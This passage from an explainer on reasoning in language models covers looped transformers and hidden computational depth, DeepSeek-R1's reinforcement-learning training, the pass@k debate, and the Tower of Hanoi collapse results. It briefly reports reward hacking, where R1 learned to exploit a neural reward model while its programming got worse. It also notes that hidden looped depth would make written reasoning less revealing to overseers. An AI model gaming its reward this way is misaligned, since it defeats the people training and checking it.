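Loops do carry more information than written tokens. A written token brings about 15 bits back to the bottom layer, by Zhu and colleagues' estimate, while a loop passes on the entire running state, which is thousands of numbers at every position. That suits problems with many intermediate results to track. However, each loop repeats the arithmetic for the whole text. The longest liar puzzles have 336 tokens, so eight loops take 8 × 336 = 2,688 single-position runs of the stack. Reading the same puzzle once and then writing 16 one-token steps would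 take about 352. The loops are still quick, because the hardware can process all 336 positions at the same time, while written tokens have to be produced one after another.

Ouro also has a trained gate that can save some of this arithmetic by stopping early. When Gan and colleagues used the gate, SanSi ran 4.5 loops on average with no loss of accuracy. On liar chains, it averaged 3.6 loops for one-step chains and 7.7 for sixteen-step chains. According to Inc. Russia, Z.ai is looking into something similar for its next models, so that hard problems get more loops than easy ones.

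A model can of course do both, and GLM-5.4 does. It gets its 106 layer runs for every token it writes.

### When depth grows with the length of the text

The loops described so far add a fixed amount of depth to each pass. A looped network's hidden depth can also keep growing as the text gets longer, depending on what the network is built to store.

A transformer caches the attention keys and values from earlier tokens, and each layer reads only the entries that the same layer saved. At a new token, for example, layer 5 reads only layer 5's entries, so later layers' results can't reach earlier layers through the cache.

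With loops, layer 5 runs several times at each token and saves something different each time. In the safest arrangement, every loop has its own cache. The first loop at a new token reads what the first loop saved earlier, the second loop reads what the second loop saved, and the longest hidden chain is still one pass long. But this takes a lot of memory. For a text of a million tokens, looping 28 of 78 layers would make the cache about a third larger, and looping everything eight times would make it eight times as large. Developers therefore look for ways to share one cache between loops, and the effect on depth depends on the direction of the sharing:

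- Later loops can read the cache of the first loop. *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* describes this version, in which the second loop skips computing new keys and values and only looks up the old ones with a new query. No late result gets back to an early loop, so the depth stays bounded.
- Early loops can read the cache of the last loop. Then the first loop at token 2 starts from results that token 1 only reached in its final loop. Token 2 builds on them through all its loops and hands its own final results to the first loop at token 3. The chain gets longer with every token.

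Huginn has a version of the latter. If ten loops share five storage slots, loop 6 overwrites loop 1's slot, so loop 1 at the next token reads what loop 6 left there. No token gets more than ten loops, but over 1,000 tokens the longest path could run through several thousand. Huginn's developers note that this makes the computation deeper than the number of loops.

Under such a scheme, the length of the chain hardly depends on the content of the tokens. A row of dots gives an ordinary transformer more room to compute but no more depth, whereas here it would add depth. The more a model computes this way, the less people could learn from its written reasoning about how it reached an answer.

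*Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (2026), by a team that includes Microsoft researchers, studies networks that deliberately reuse their layers by feeding the late state of each token into the computation of the next. The team inserted a hidden "thought token" after every ordinary token, so that the same layers run a second time, and compared the result with a network that had twice the layers and no thought tokens. Both ran the same number of layers per written token. For networks of 16 and 20 layers, the thought token recovered 67% and 81% of the improvement from doubling the layers, with about 48% fewer parameters. That improvement was small, around 0.02 bits per byte of text by these figures. The networks were also small and were judged on how well they predicted text, so the results may not carry over to long chains of reasoning.

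Sharing a cache between loops saves memory, but the longer path through the network helps only if the model has learned to pass useful information along it. *Closing the Loop* (2026) introduces OrbitLM, a looped model with 1.86 billion parameters, and tests letting all loops use the last loop's cache for the tokens the model has written. Ouro's developers had reported almost no loss from this, but OrbitLM's predictions drifted away from those made with the full cache as the reasoning got longer. The KL divergence between them grew from 0.03 to 3.6 over 4,096 tokens. Putting all loops into a single cache failed completely.

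According to OhmyNews, the two loops in GLM-5.4 share one cache for distant text and keep separate caches for the most recent stretch. If the first loop fills the shared cache, the model's depth is bounded. If the second loop fills it, a hidden chain could get longer by jumping back to the first loop, but only across a gap wider than the recent stretch. If that stretch were 1,000 tokens, for example, a text of a million tokens would allow at most about 1,000 such jumps.

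### Whether GPT-6 Astra loops

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, people suspected that it was a looped transformer. Raschka (2026) treats this as a rumour in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, an explainer from the following week. OpenAI hasn't published the design, though Pachocki has said its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

Then a programmer published LatentMathBench, a test of long calculations in the head. The prompt gives four variables their starting values and lists a long series of updates. With a = 8, b = 9, c = 2 and d = 3, it might begin like this:

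| Update | New value |
|---|---|
| b = b − d | 6 |
| d = a + 1 | 9 |
| b = b − c | 4 |
| c = d − b | 5 |
| d = d // a (divide and drop the remainder) | 1 |

The model sees only the updates and must reply with a single number, the final value of one variable. The score is the number of steps at which a model gets half the answers right. Astra's score was about four times that of the next best OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and seven times that of GPT-4. According to OpenAI's count, the model used no reasoning tokens in any of the runs included in the score.

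The benchmark's author then noticed that, on some long but simple tests, Astra seemed able to predict the result without doing all the steps. The last row of the table shows how this could happen. Dividing by 8 gives 1 for every value of d from 8 to 15, so a model that had lost track of d could still be right. The author made two stricter versions whose operations don't discard information in this way. One uses only swaps, and the other uses addition, subtraction and a bit-by-bit operation called exclusive or. All models scored lower on these versions, but Astra still led by a factor of about three.

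The author concludes that the depth of the computation, however OpenAI defines it, doesn't predict well how many steps a model can do without writing out its reasoning. This seems right. Even without loops, a network that has learned to combine swaps in pairs can follow far more of them than it has layers. Astra may simply have learned better methods than its predecessors, perhaps from practice on similar problems. Outsiders can't check how OpenAI runs the model, beyond the token count that OpenAI reports. The comparison lacks Anthropic's newest models because Anthropic's systems blocked the author's requests.

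The author originally worried that Astra might share its cache between loops. Pachocki's factor of two could refer to the depth of one pass or to the longest path through a whole answer, and only the second reading would rule out a depth that grows with the text. Another reader objected that OpenAI's further statements point away from recurrence and would be close to lies if Astra did share its cache. A modest loop is harder to rule out from the numbers alone, because a model that ran a third of its layers twice, as GLM-5.4 does, would stay well within a factor of two. But nothing public shows that Astra loops its layers or that its hidden depth grows with length.

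## What reinforcement learning added to DeepSeek-R1

Loops let a network compute more before it picks each token. Reinforcement learning changes which tokens the model writes, without changing the amount of computation per token. One of the best-documented examples is DeepSeek-R1, whose training is described in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). A peer-reviewed version of the paper appeared in Nature that September. One outside researcher told Scientific American (*Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, 2025) that the model had been "quite influential". DeepSeek-R1 is also central to a dispute about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more often.

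### Rewarding right answers

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. The model had been pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens but not trained further. DeepSeek first turned it into R1-Zero using only reinforcement learning, with no worked solutions to imitate. It used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning between two markers and then give its answer.

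A program scored each attempt in two ways. For maths problems, the accuracy reward compared the final answer with the reference answer and gave 1 or 0. For programming problems, it ran the code on test cases. The format reward checked that the reasoning stood between the markers. Neither reward assessed the reasoning itself, so an attempt that reached the right answer through faulty steps scored as high as a sound one. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training problems because a program can't easily check them. It also avoided using a second neural network to score attempts, since a model in training can learn to exploit that network's mistakes.

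### The GRPO update

The scores have to become changes to the parameters. DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same problem. If attempt i gets reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a model makes four attempts at the octopus problem from earlier and answers 105, 24, 28 and 2,520. Only 105 is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433. The right attempt gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

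Training then adjusts the parameters to increase

J = average over i of min( ρᵢAᵢ , clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Aᵢ ) − β × KL

where ρᵢ is the probability of attempt i under the new parameters divided by its probability under the old ones. Before the update every ρᵢ is 1, the advantages cancel and the first term is 0. If an update makes the right attempt 10% more likely and each wrong one 2% less likely, the first term rises to (1.1 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.98 × 0.58)/4, or about 0.05. So the model moves towards the attempts that worked.

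The other parts keep the model from changing too fast. "Clip" confines ρ to a range, so raising a probability by more than a factor of 1 + ε brings no further gain. DeepSeek set a loose limit in R1's first round of reinforcement learning, with ε at 10. KL measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps. The weight on this term, β, was only 0.001.

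Training reinforces a correct attempt most strongly when correct attempts are rare. DeepSeek drew 16 attempts per problem. If only one is right, its advantage, which sets how strongly it is reinforced, is 3.87, whereas if 15 are right, each gets only 0.26. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

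An older method, PPO, trains a second network, usually about as big as the model itself, to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. This prediction is hard when the model writes long chains of thought, because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. GRPO doesn't need the second network because it uses the group's average reward instead.

### Scores and response length

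R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. On the 2024 AIME, its accuracy with one attempt per problem rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%.

The rise from 15.6% overstates what reinforcement learning on reasoning adds to a usable model, because a raw base model is poor at answering questions. DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek made from the same base model with more conventional training, scored 39.2%, which still leaves a gain of nearly 39 points. Leaked test questions probably don't explain that gain. DeepSeek removed training text that overlapped with the test problems, though it admits that paraphrases could have survived. On the 2025 AIME, which took place after the training, the finished R1 solved 75% of the problems and V3 solved 22%.

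R1-Zero's responses also got longer throughout training, although the reward did not favor longer responses. Length and accuracy both jumped at step 8,200, but DeepSeek raised the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at that step. On 366 competition problems from 2024, the finished R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning, with fewer than 7,000 on easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. It solved 61.8% of the problems. GPT-4o averaged 711 tokens and solved 24.7%.

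Extra attempts didn't close that gap. When DeepSeek took the most common of GPT-4o's 64 answers to each problem on the 2024 AIME, GPT-4o's score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Separate attempts can't build on one another the way later steps in one long chain can build on earlier ones.

### The "aha moment"

R1-Zero also began to check its own work. Guo and colleagues' best-known example comes from partway through training. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of

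√(a − √(a + x)) = x, with a > 1

The model squared both sides twice and reached x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. It then wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the original equation.

Going back makes sense here because squaring can introduce false solutions. For a = 3, the last equation has four solutions, 1, −2, 2.30 and −1.30, but only x = 1 satisfies the original. However, the published excerpt only shows the model starting the same squaring again, so it shows a habit of rechecking but no new insight.

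To measure the habit, Guo and colleagues counted ten words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" in the responses. The total rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. But longer responses have more room for any word, and the late rise in "wait" roughly coincides with the higher token limit, so the counts don't establish a sudden change in how the model reasons.

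There is also evidence that base models can write long, reflective solutions without reinforcement learning. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) drew 2,048 solutions from a base model for the hardest 2024 AIME problems. The correct solutions they picked out by hand tended to be long and to include reflection on earlier steps. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that V3-Base's pretraining data contained a great deal of worked reasoning, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

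To rule out the influence of earlier reasoning models, DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning on Qwen2-Math-7B, released a month before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the instruction-trained version. So the gain doesn't depend on text copied from o1. But people were correcting themselves in writing on the web long before o1, and a base model can learn the habit from them.

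It also isn't clear how much rechecking helps. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, collected 16 solutions per question from each of ten reasoning models, including R1, on 300 competition maths problems and 198 graduate-level science questions. A language model labelled the passages that went back over earlier work. For most models, longer solutions and those with more rechecking were less often right than other solutions to the same question. On maths, however, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's solutions with more rechecking were more often right.

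This doesn't prove that rechecking does harm, because a model that has gone wrong has more to recheck. The best predictor of a wrong answer was the share of steps in abandoned attempts. When Feng and colleagues cut these attempts out of incorrect solutions, accuracy rose substantially. Abandoned attempts seem to keep influencing the model, which makes sense because it can attend to everything it has written.

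### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. DeepSeek turned it into a product in four stages:

- It trained the base model on a few thousand readable solutions. R1-Zero had produced most of the raw material, and people and DeepSeek-V3 had rewritten it.
- It ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems again, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
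- It trained on about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 were correct reasoning solutions from the previous stage, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and translation.
- It ran a last round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

The table gives the results after each stage. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions about format, and in ArenaHard another model judges the quality of answers to users' requests.

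| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | IF-Eval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 75.8% | 46.6% | 53.6% |
| After the readable solutions | 59.0% | 66.1% | 71.7% | 77.0% |
| After more reasoning practice | 74.0% | 70.7% | 72.0% | 73.2% |
| After the 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 71.2% | 78.1% | 75.6% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 83.3% | 92.3% |

R1 is only slightly better than R1-Zero at competition maths and is worse at graduate-level science. The later training stages mostly made the model easier to use. Training it to write more like a person initially lowered its AIME score by 19 points, which further reinforcement learning recovered.

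DeepSeek rewarded helpful answers using scores from a neural network, a kind of reward it had avoided for R1-Zero. It used these scores only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps. With more steps, the model learned to exploit the network's scoring, and its reward kept rising while its programming got worse. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, says such rewards are feasible only once the earlier stages have made the model's reasoning solid.

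DeepSeek reports that training R1-Zero, creating training examples and training R1 took about 147,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which would cost $294,000 at $2 an hour. These figures exclude pretraining the base model.

### Copying R1 into smaller models

Distillation is much simpler than GRPO. DeepSeek took six models from the Qwen and Llama families and trained them to reproduce the 800,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. The six include the distilled Qwen models that Hu and colleagues tested, whose layers kept roughly the roles they had before distillation.

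| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled, 1.5B | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Distilled, 7B | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Distilled, 14B | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Distilled, 32B | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Reinforcement learning only, 32B | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

The distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model beats GPT-4o by a wide margin at competition maths but is far behind it at science and programming. It started from a model specialised in maths, and a small network probably can't store as much scientific knowledge as a large one.

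The two 32-billion-parameter models started from the same family of base models, but the one trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning scored 26 points lower on AIME than the distilled one. Early in the project, DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning alone on two smaller models, a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and their responses became longer but also repetitive. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to need a model that can already produce some good solutions, whereas distillation can supply them from another model.

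### Giving the base model more attempts

Yue and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning adds no new reasoning. They base this on pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a test has ten problems, and the base model solves each on 10% of its attempts. Training raises that rate to 90% on seven problems and lowers it to zero on the other three.

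| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 63% |
| 4 | 34% | 70% |
| 12 | 72% | 70% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 70% |

The trained model does far better than the base model when each gets one attempt at a problem. But it can no longer solve three problems that the base model occasionally gets right, so the base model overtakes it when each gets twelve attempts.

Yue and colleagues found curves like these in practice. They compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained with GRPO, on six maths benchmarks. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as k rose to the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and maths problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On the 2024 AIME, two other trained models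 began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but were also overtaken. Tests on programming and on problems with images gave the same pattern, though the baseline models in those tests had already had some further training.

They also report that

- the share of problems solved within 256 attempts often fell as reinforcement learning went on
- six different reinforcement-learning algorithms gave similar results
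- the base model already assigned reasonable probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote
- distillation, by contrast, could extend what a model solves

Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve a given problem within 128 attempts 12% of the time, and within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved on fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K and 5 of 6 on the AIME, leaving out one unclear case. The trained model had similar results, with 23 of 25 and 4 of 6. So the base model's successes were mostly real, but the AIME check covers very few problems.

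### What would follow if the finding held generally

Pretraining would then limit which problems a model can solve, and reinforcement learning would only bring the model closer to that limit. Yue and colleagues measure the remaining gap by comparing the trained model's score on one attempt with the base model's score on 256 attempts. The gap was still large for every algorithm they tested, so reinforcement learning would have much room for further gains. But solving problems beyond the base model's reach would require more pretraining or a stronger teacher.

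It would also change what we can conclude from R1's training about question (a), whether the whole system carries out longer serial computations. The base model could already write long chains of dependent steps, and reinforcement learning would have made it do so routinely without enabling any computation that was impossible before.

That would still be very useful. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of 256 attempts is right, but a user who can't check the answers doesn't know which one that is. GPT-4o's score, mentioned above, hardly improved with 64 attempts because a majority vote discards rare right answers.

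It is unclear whether the finding applies to R1. R1 solved 79.8% of the 2024 AIME problems with one attempt and 90.0% within 64, but DeepSeek gives no 64-attempt figure for V3-Base. V3-Base has about twenty times as many parameters as the largest model in Yue and colleagues' maths tests. R1-Zero trained for much longer than some of the models they tested, including a programming model that trained for only 832 steps.

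### Problems that no attempt solves

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) traces the limit to the GRPO update. To improve further, a model would have to learn from the hardest problems, but all its attempts at those fail, so every advantage is zero and it learns nothing from them.

Their remedy starts by sampling 256 attempts at each training problem to find the limit of what the model can solve. They choose ten problems that the model solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it didn't solve in 256. A stronger model writes solutions to these twenty, and the smaller model trains on them briefly. They then run ordinary GRPO on a range of problems that still includes some the model can solve. They repeat the cycle three times.

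They tried this on five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and on MATH problems. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while with ordinary reinforcement learning it fell by 0.5 points.

The second figure confirms Yue and colleagues' result for standard training. The first is harder to interpret because the method includes solutions from a stronger model, and Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation can help a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. Twenty solutions per round is far fewer than the 800,000 that DeepSeek used, so reinforcement learning probably produced much of the improvement once it had some successes to reward, though the new ideas may still have come from the stronger model.

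*ProRL* (2025), by researchers at Nvidia, makes a stronger claim for reinforcement learning. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for longer than usual and on a wider mix of tasks, including logic puzzles. They report that it solved some problems that the starting model never solved, however many attempts it had. They used no teacher model in this training, but the starting model was the smallest of DeepSeek's distilled models and had already learned from R1. Cai and colleagues also acknowledge findings that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model solves.

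### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the measure, pass@k. Reinforcement learning makes a model's attempts more alike, and pass@k at large k favours varied attempts. A model that uses one good method per problem will score lower than one that tries many, even if it has forgotten nothing important. Lucky guesses add noise on the AIME, but they can't account for the results in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests. Cai and colleagues mention other studies that judge the reasoning as well as the final answer and reach more favourable conclusions about reinforcement learning.

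Longer training could help because it gives the model more chances to be rewarded for solutions it rarely finds. If the model solves a problem once in 256 attempts, a group of 16 attempts has about a 6% chance of containing a correct one. R1-Zero went through its training problems only 1.6 times, so it would most likely never get a reward for such a problem. After 30 passes, the chance of at least one reward would be about 85%. But if training meanwhile narrows the range of the model's attempts, as Yue and colleagues observed, the rare solution may disappear before the model finds it. Longer training therefore also needs some way of preserving variety in the attempts.

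Whether reinforcement learning appears to add new abilities probably depends most on the type of task. Pretraining data contain a lot of school and competition maths, so a base model usually has some chance of solving such problems, and reinforcement learning mainly raises that chance. The base model may have no workable approach to an unfamiliar puzzle, so any success after training looks like a new ability. Consistent with this explanation, Yue and colleagues tested mainly standard maths and programming, while the claim that training lets models solve problems they previously could not solve at all comes from a study that added puzzles.

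Whether a model "never solves" a problem is also a matter of degree, because a language model gives every possible text some probability. Yue and colleagues note that even random tokens would eventually spell out a proof, given an astronomical number of attempts. A model that goes from one success in a billion attempts to one in two has gained an ability by any practical standard, even though it could technically produce the solution before. Their result looks solid for the training methods and model sizes they tested, but it isn't strong evidence of a permanent limit on what reinforcement learning can add.

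### How much length a deep argument needs

If reinforcement learning mostly makes existing reasoning more reliable, a model might also learn to reason well in fewer words. *ReEfBench* (Fu, Gu et al., 2026) tested this with logic problems built from made-up words, so that knowledge of the world couldn't help. In a typical step, x is an A and every A is a B, so x is a B. The logical depth of a statement is the number of layers of such steps between it and the given facts. The hardest problems had a depth of 11 and included irrelevant facts as distractions. Fu and colleagues used a language model to split each answer into statements, and a program then found the deepest valid one.

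They conclude that models with short written steps have almost caught up. Among older models, QwQ-32B, which writes long chains, got 97% deeper than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which doesn't. Among newer ones, they put the gap at less than 10%. However, the depths they list for individual models on the hardest problems imply larger gaps:

| Long chain / short chain | Tokens written | Depth reached | Gap from these depths | Gap as stated |
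|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B / Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 5,700 / 700 | 7.12 / 2.90 | 146% | 97.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, thinking on / off | 3,500 / 1,400 | 10.27 / 7.82 | 31% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, Thinking / Instruct version | 16,800 / 3,400 | 10.54 / 9.96 | 6% | 1.6% |

Both sets of figures are supposed to describe the same level of difficulty, and it is unclear why they don't match. By either set, the gap has shrunk a lot. It has nearly closed for the specialised Qwen3 models, but Opus 4.5 still gets almost a third deeper with long reasoning.

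Qwen3-235B-Instruct's chains were short only by comparison. It wrote 3,400 tokens on the hardest problems, nearly as many as Opus 4.5 with thinking switched on, so its results don't show that a model can do without written steps. They do suggest that the other Qwen model used much of its 16,800 tokens to search and repeat itself. Fu and colleagues found that the short-chain models that reached the greatest depth had been trained partly on reasoning problems and still rechecked their work in about 1 to 2% of their steps. Reasoning training may therefore matter more than the length of the chain.

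The distilled models are the clearest example of long reasoning with little depth. On the hardest problems, the 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 wrote 6,000 tokens, compared with 3,500 for Opus 4.5, but reached a depth of only 4.8.

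## Whether long reasoning holds up in the Tower of Hanoi

To test question (c), whether accuracy holds as the number of dependent steps grows, researchers need a task that gets longer without changing in other ways. The Tower of Hanoi comes close. It has three pegs, with a stack of disks on the left-hand one. The player must move the stack to the right-hand peg one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Three disks take seven moves. The table lists the disks on each peg from the bottom up, with 1 as the smallest.

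| Move | Disk | From and to | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | left to right | 3, 2 | | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | left to middle | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | right to middle | 3 | 2, 1 | |
| 4 | 3 | left to right | | 2, 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | middle to left | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | middle to right | 1 | | 3, 2 |
| 7 | 1 | left to right | | | 3, 2, 1 |

To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 out of the way, then the largest, then the n − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and ten disks take 1,023. Unlike repeated squaring, the puzzle has a shortcut. Counting from the smallest, the number of the disk that moves at step k is one more than the number of times 2 divides k, so move 4 takes disk 3. Each move is easy, so the puzzle tests whether a model can make many easy moves without a mistake.

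### Apple's four puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, reported that reasoning models collapse once such puzzles get large enough. The team, based at Apple, used four puzzles:

- the Tower of Hanoi
- Checker Jumping, where n red and n blue checkers on a line have to swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour
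- River Crossing, where actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too
- Blocks World, where the player rearranges stacks of lettered blocks

A program checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole solution wrong. The team ran each model 25 times at each puzzle size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and the 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1.

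On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and every model scored about zero on the largest. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning was nearly perfect at five disks, and the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight. Around that point, they started to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left.

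The results on medium-sized puzzles matter for the dispute about reinforcement learning. On standard maths problems, the team found, much as Yue and colleagues had, that models without reasoning caught up with reasoning models when they got more attempts and the same total number of tokens. They didn't catch up on medium-sized puzzles, so one long chain of reasoning could do something that many short ones couldn't.

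The models collapsed at about the same number of disks even when the prompt included the solution method. Shojaee and colleagues had expected following a method to take much less work than finding one, and concluded that the models have trouble carrying out logical steps.

Critics replied that the models already knew the Hanoi method, so the hint told them nothing new. The Apple team therefore repeated the test on Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and again saw no improvement. But the method they supplied for that puzzle tries every possible move and backtracks from dead ends, so a model that followed it would still have to search for the right moves. The Hanoi result is easier to interpret, and it suggests that the models knew the method but failed to carry it out.

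### How small errors become a collapse

Suppose a model gets each move right with probability p, and errors are independent. It then solves n disks with probability

p^(2ⁿ − 1)

A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time solves the ten-disk puzzle 36% of the time. The table also shows the length of the move list, assuming about ten tokens per move.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Solved at 99% per move | At 99.9% | At 99.99% |
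|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | about 0 | 1.7% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | about 0 | about 0 | 4% |

Adding a disk roughly squares the chance of success, so even a steady error rate per move looks like a sudden collapse when success is plotted against the number of disks. R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk puzzles, which corresponds to about one wrong move in 150. At that error rate, it would solve 43% of puzzles with seven disks, 3% with nine and 0.1% with ten.

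But a steady error rate doesn't explain everything. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got more than 100 moves into the ten-disk puzzle but failed before move 50 with twelve disks. If every move carried the same risk of error, the first mistake would come at about the same point in both. The Apple team also made R1 always pick its most likely token, and it still collapsed at eight disks. So the mistakes weren't just a result of random sampling, and their frequency depended on the size of the puzzle.

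A single mistake can invalidate a mathematical proof, as it can a Tower of Hanoi solution. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten reasoning models on 200 proof problems, from junior high school to undergraduate level. The original R1 proved only 14% of them, although it solves about 80% of AIME problems. This may be partly because its training rewarded correct final answers without checking the steps. The best model, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about 60%, but another version of the same model marked the proofs. These scores are from mid-2025 and don't describe current models.

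### Token limits, impossible crossings and programs

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came within days and argued that the collapse resulted from the design of the tests. Lawsen credits the paper mostly to Claude Opus.

One objection is that the answers become too long to fit in 64,000 tokens. At ten tokens per move, that limit leaves room for 6,400 moves, which is enough for twelve disks but not for thirteen, which need 8,191. Apple also told models in its prompt to include the complete list of moves for any solution they explored while reasoning. A model that wrote the list once while reasoning and again in its answer would run out of room at twelve disks. Failures on larger puzzles are therefore not evidence about reasoning, and Shojaee and colleagues removed everything above twelve disks from a revised version of their paper.

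However, the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, where the list of moves takes at most about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models chose to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. That may account for some failures, but in Apple's eight-disk tests the models typically made their first wrong move after 40 or 50 moves, and a choice to save space doesn't by itself explain an illegal move.

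Lawsen's objection to River Crossing is much stronger. With six or more pairs, the puzzle has no solution if the boat holds three people, yet Apple had counted these impossible puzzles as failures by the models. Apple's team dropped these sizes too, but replied that the models already failed with three pairs, which takes only eleven moves.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, 2025) repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles and giving the model ten attempts at each. It had little trouble with two-person boats, which Apple had used for three pairs, so Apple's reply doesn't hold for this model. With a four-person boat, it reliably solved puzzles of up to 100 pairs. It did worst with four or five pairs and a three-person boat.

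The 100-pair puzzle is long but repetitive. One pair can stay in the boat and ferry the other pairs across one at a time, so nobody is separated from their own agent. This takes 197 crossings, not many fewer than the 255 moves of an eight-disk Hanoi puzzle, which the same model failed. So the number of steps alone doesn't determine whether a model solves a puzzle.

Lawsen also asked four models for a short program that prints the solution for fifteen disks. They were highly accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are standard and probably in the training data, so writing one doesn't test whether a model can carry out the steps. The program is the better answer for someone who just needs the puzzle solved, but it doesn't help with question (c), because the computer makes the 32,767 moves instead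 of the model.

### One move at a time

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also tested whether long answers cause the Hanoi failures. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, with each request starting from the position the last one reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns struggled from four disks. In most trials, they kept making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

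Output length can't explain these failures. But the test made the task harder in one respect. Each request started in the middle of the puzzle, so the model had to work out again which part of the plan it was in, whereas a model that writes one long answer can just continue.

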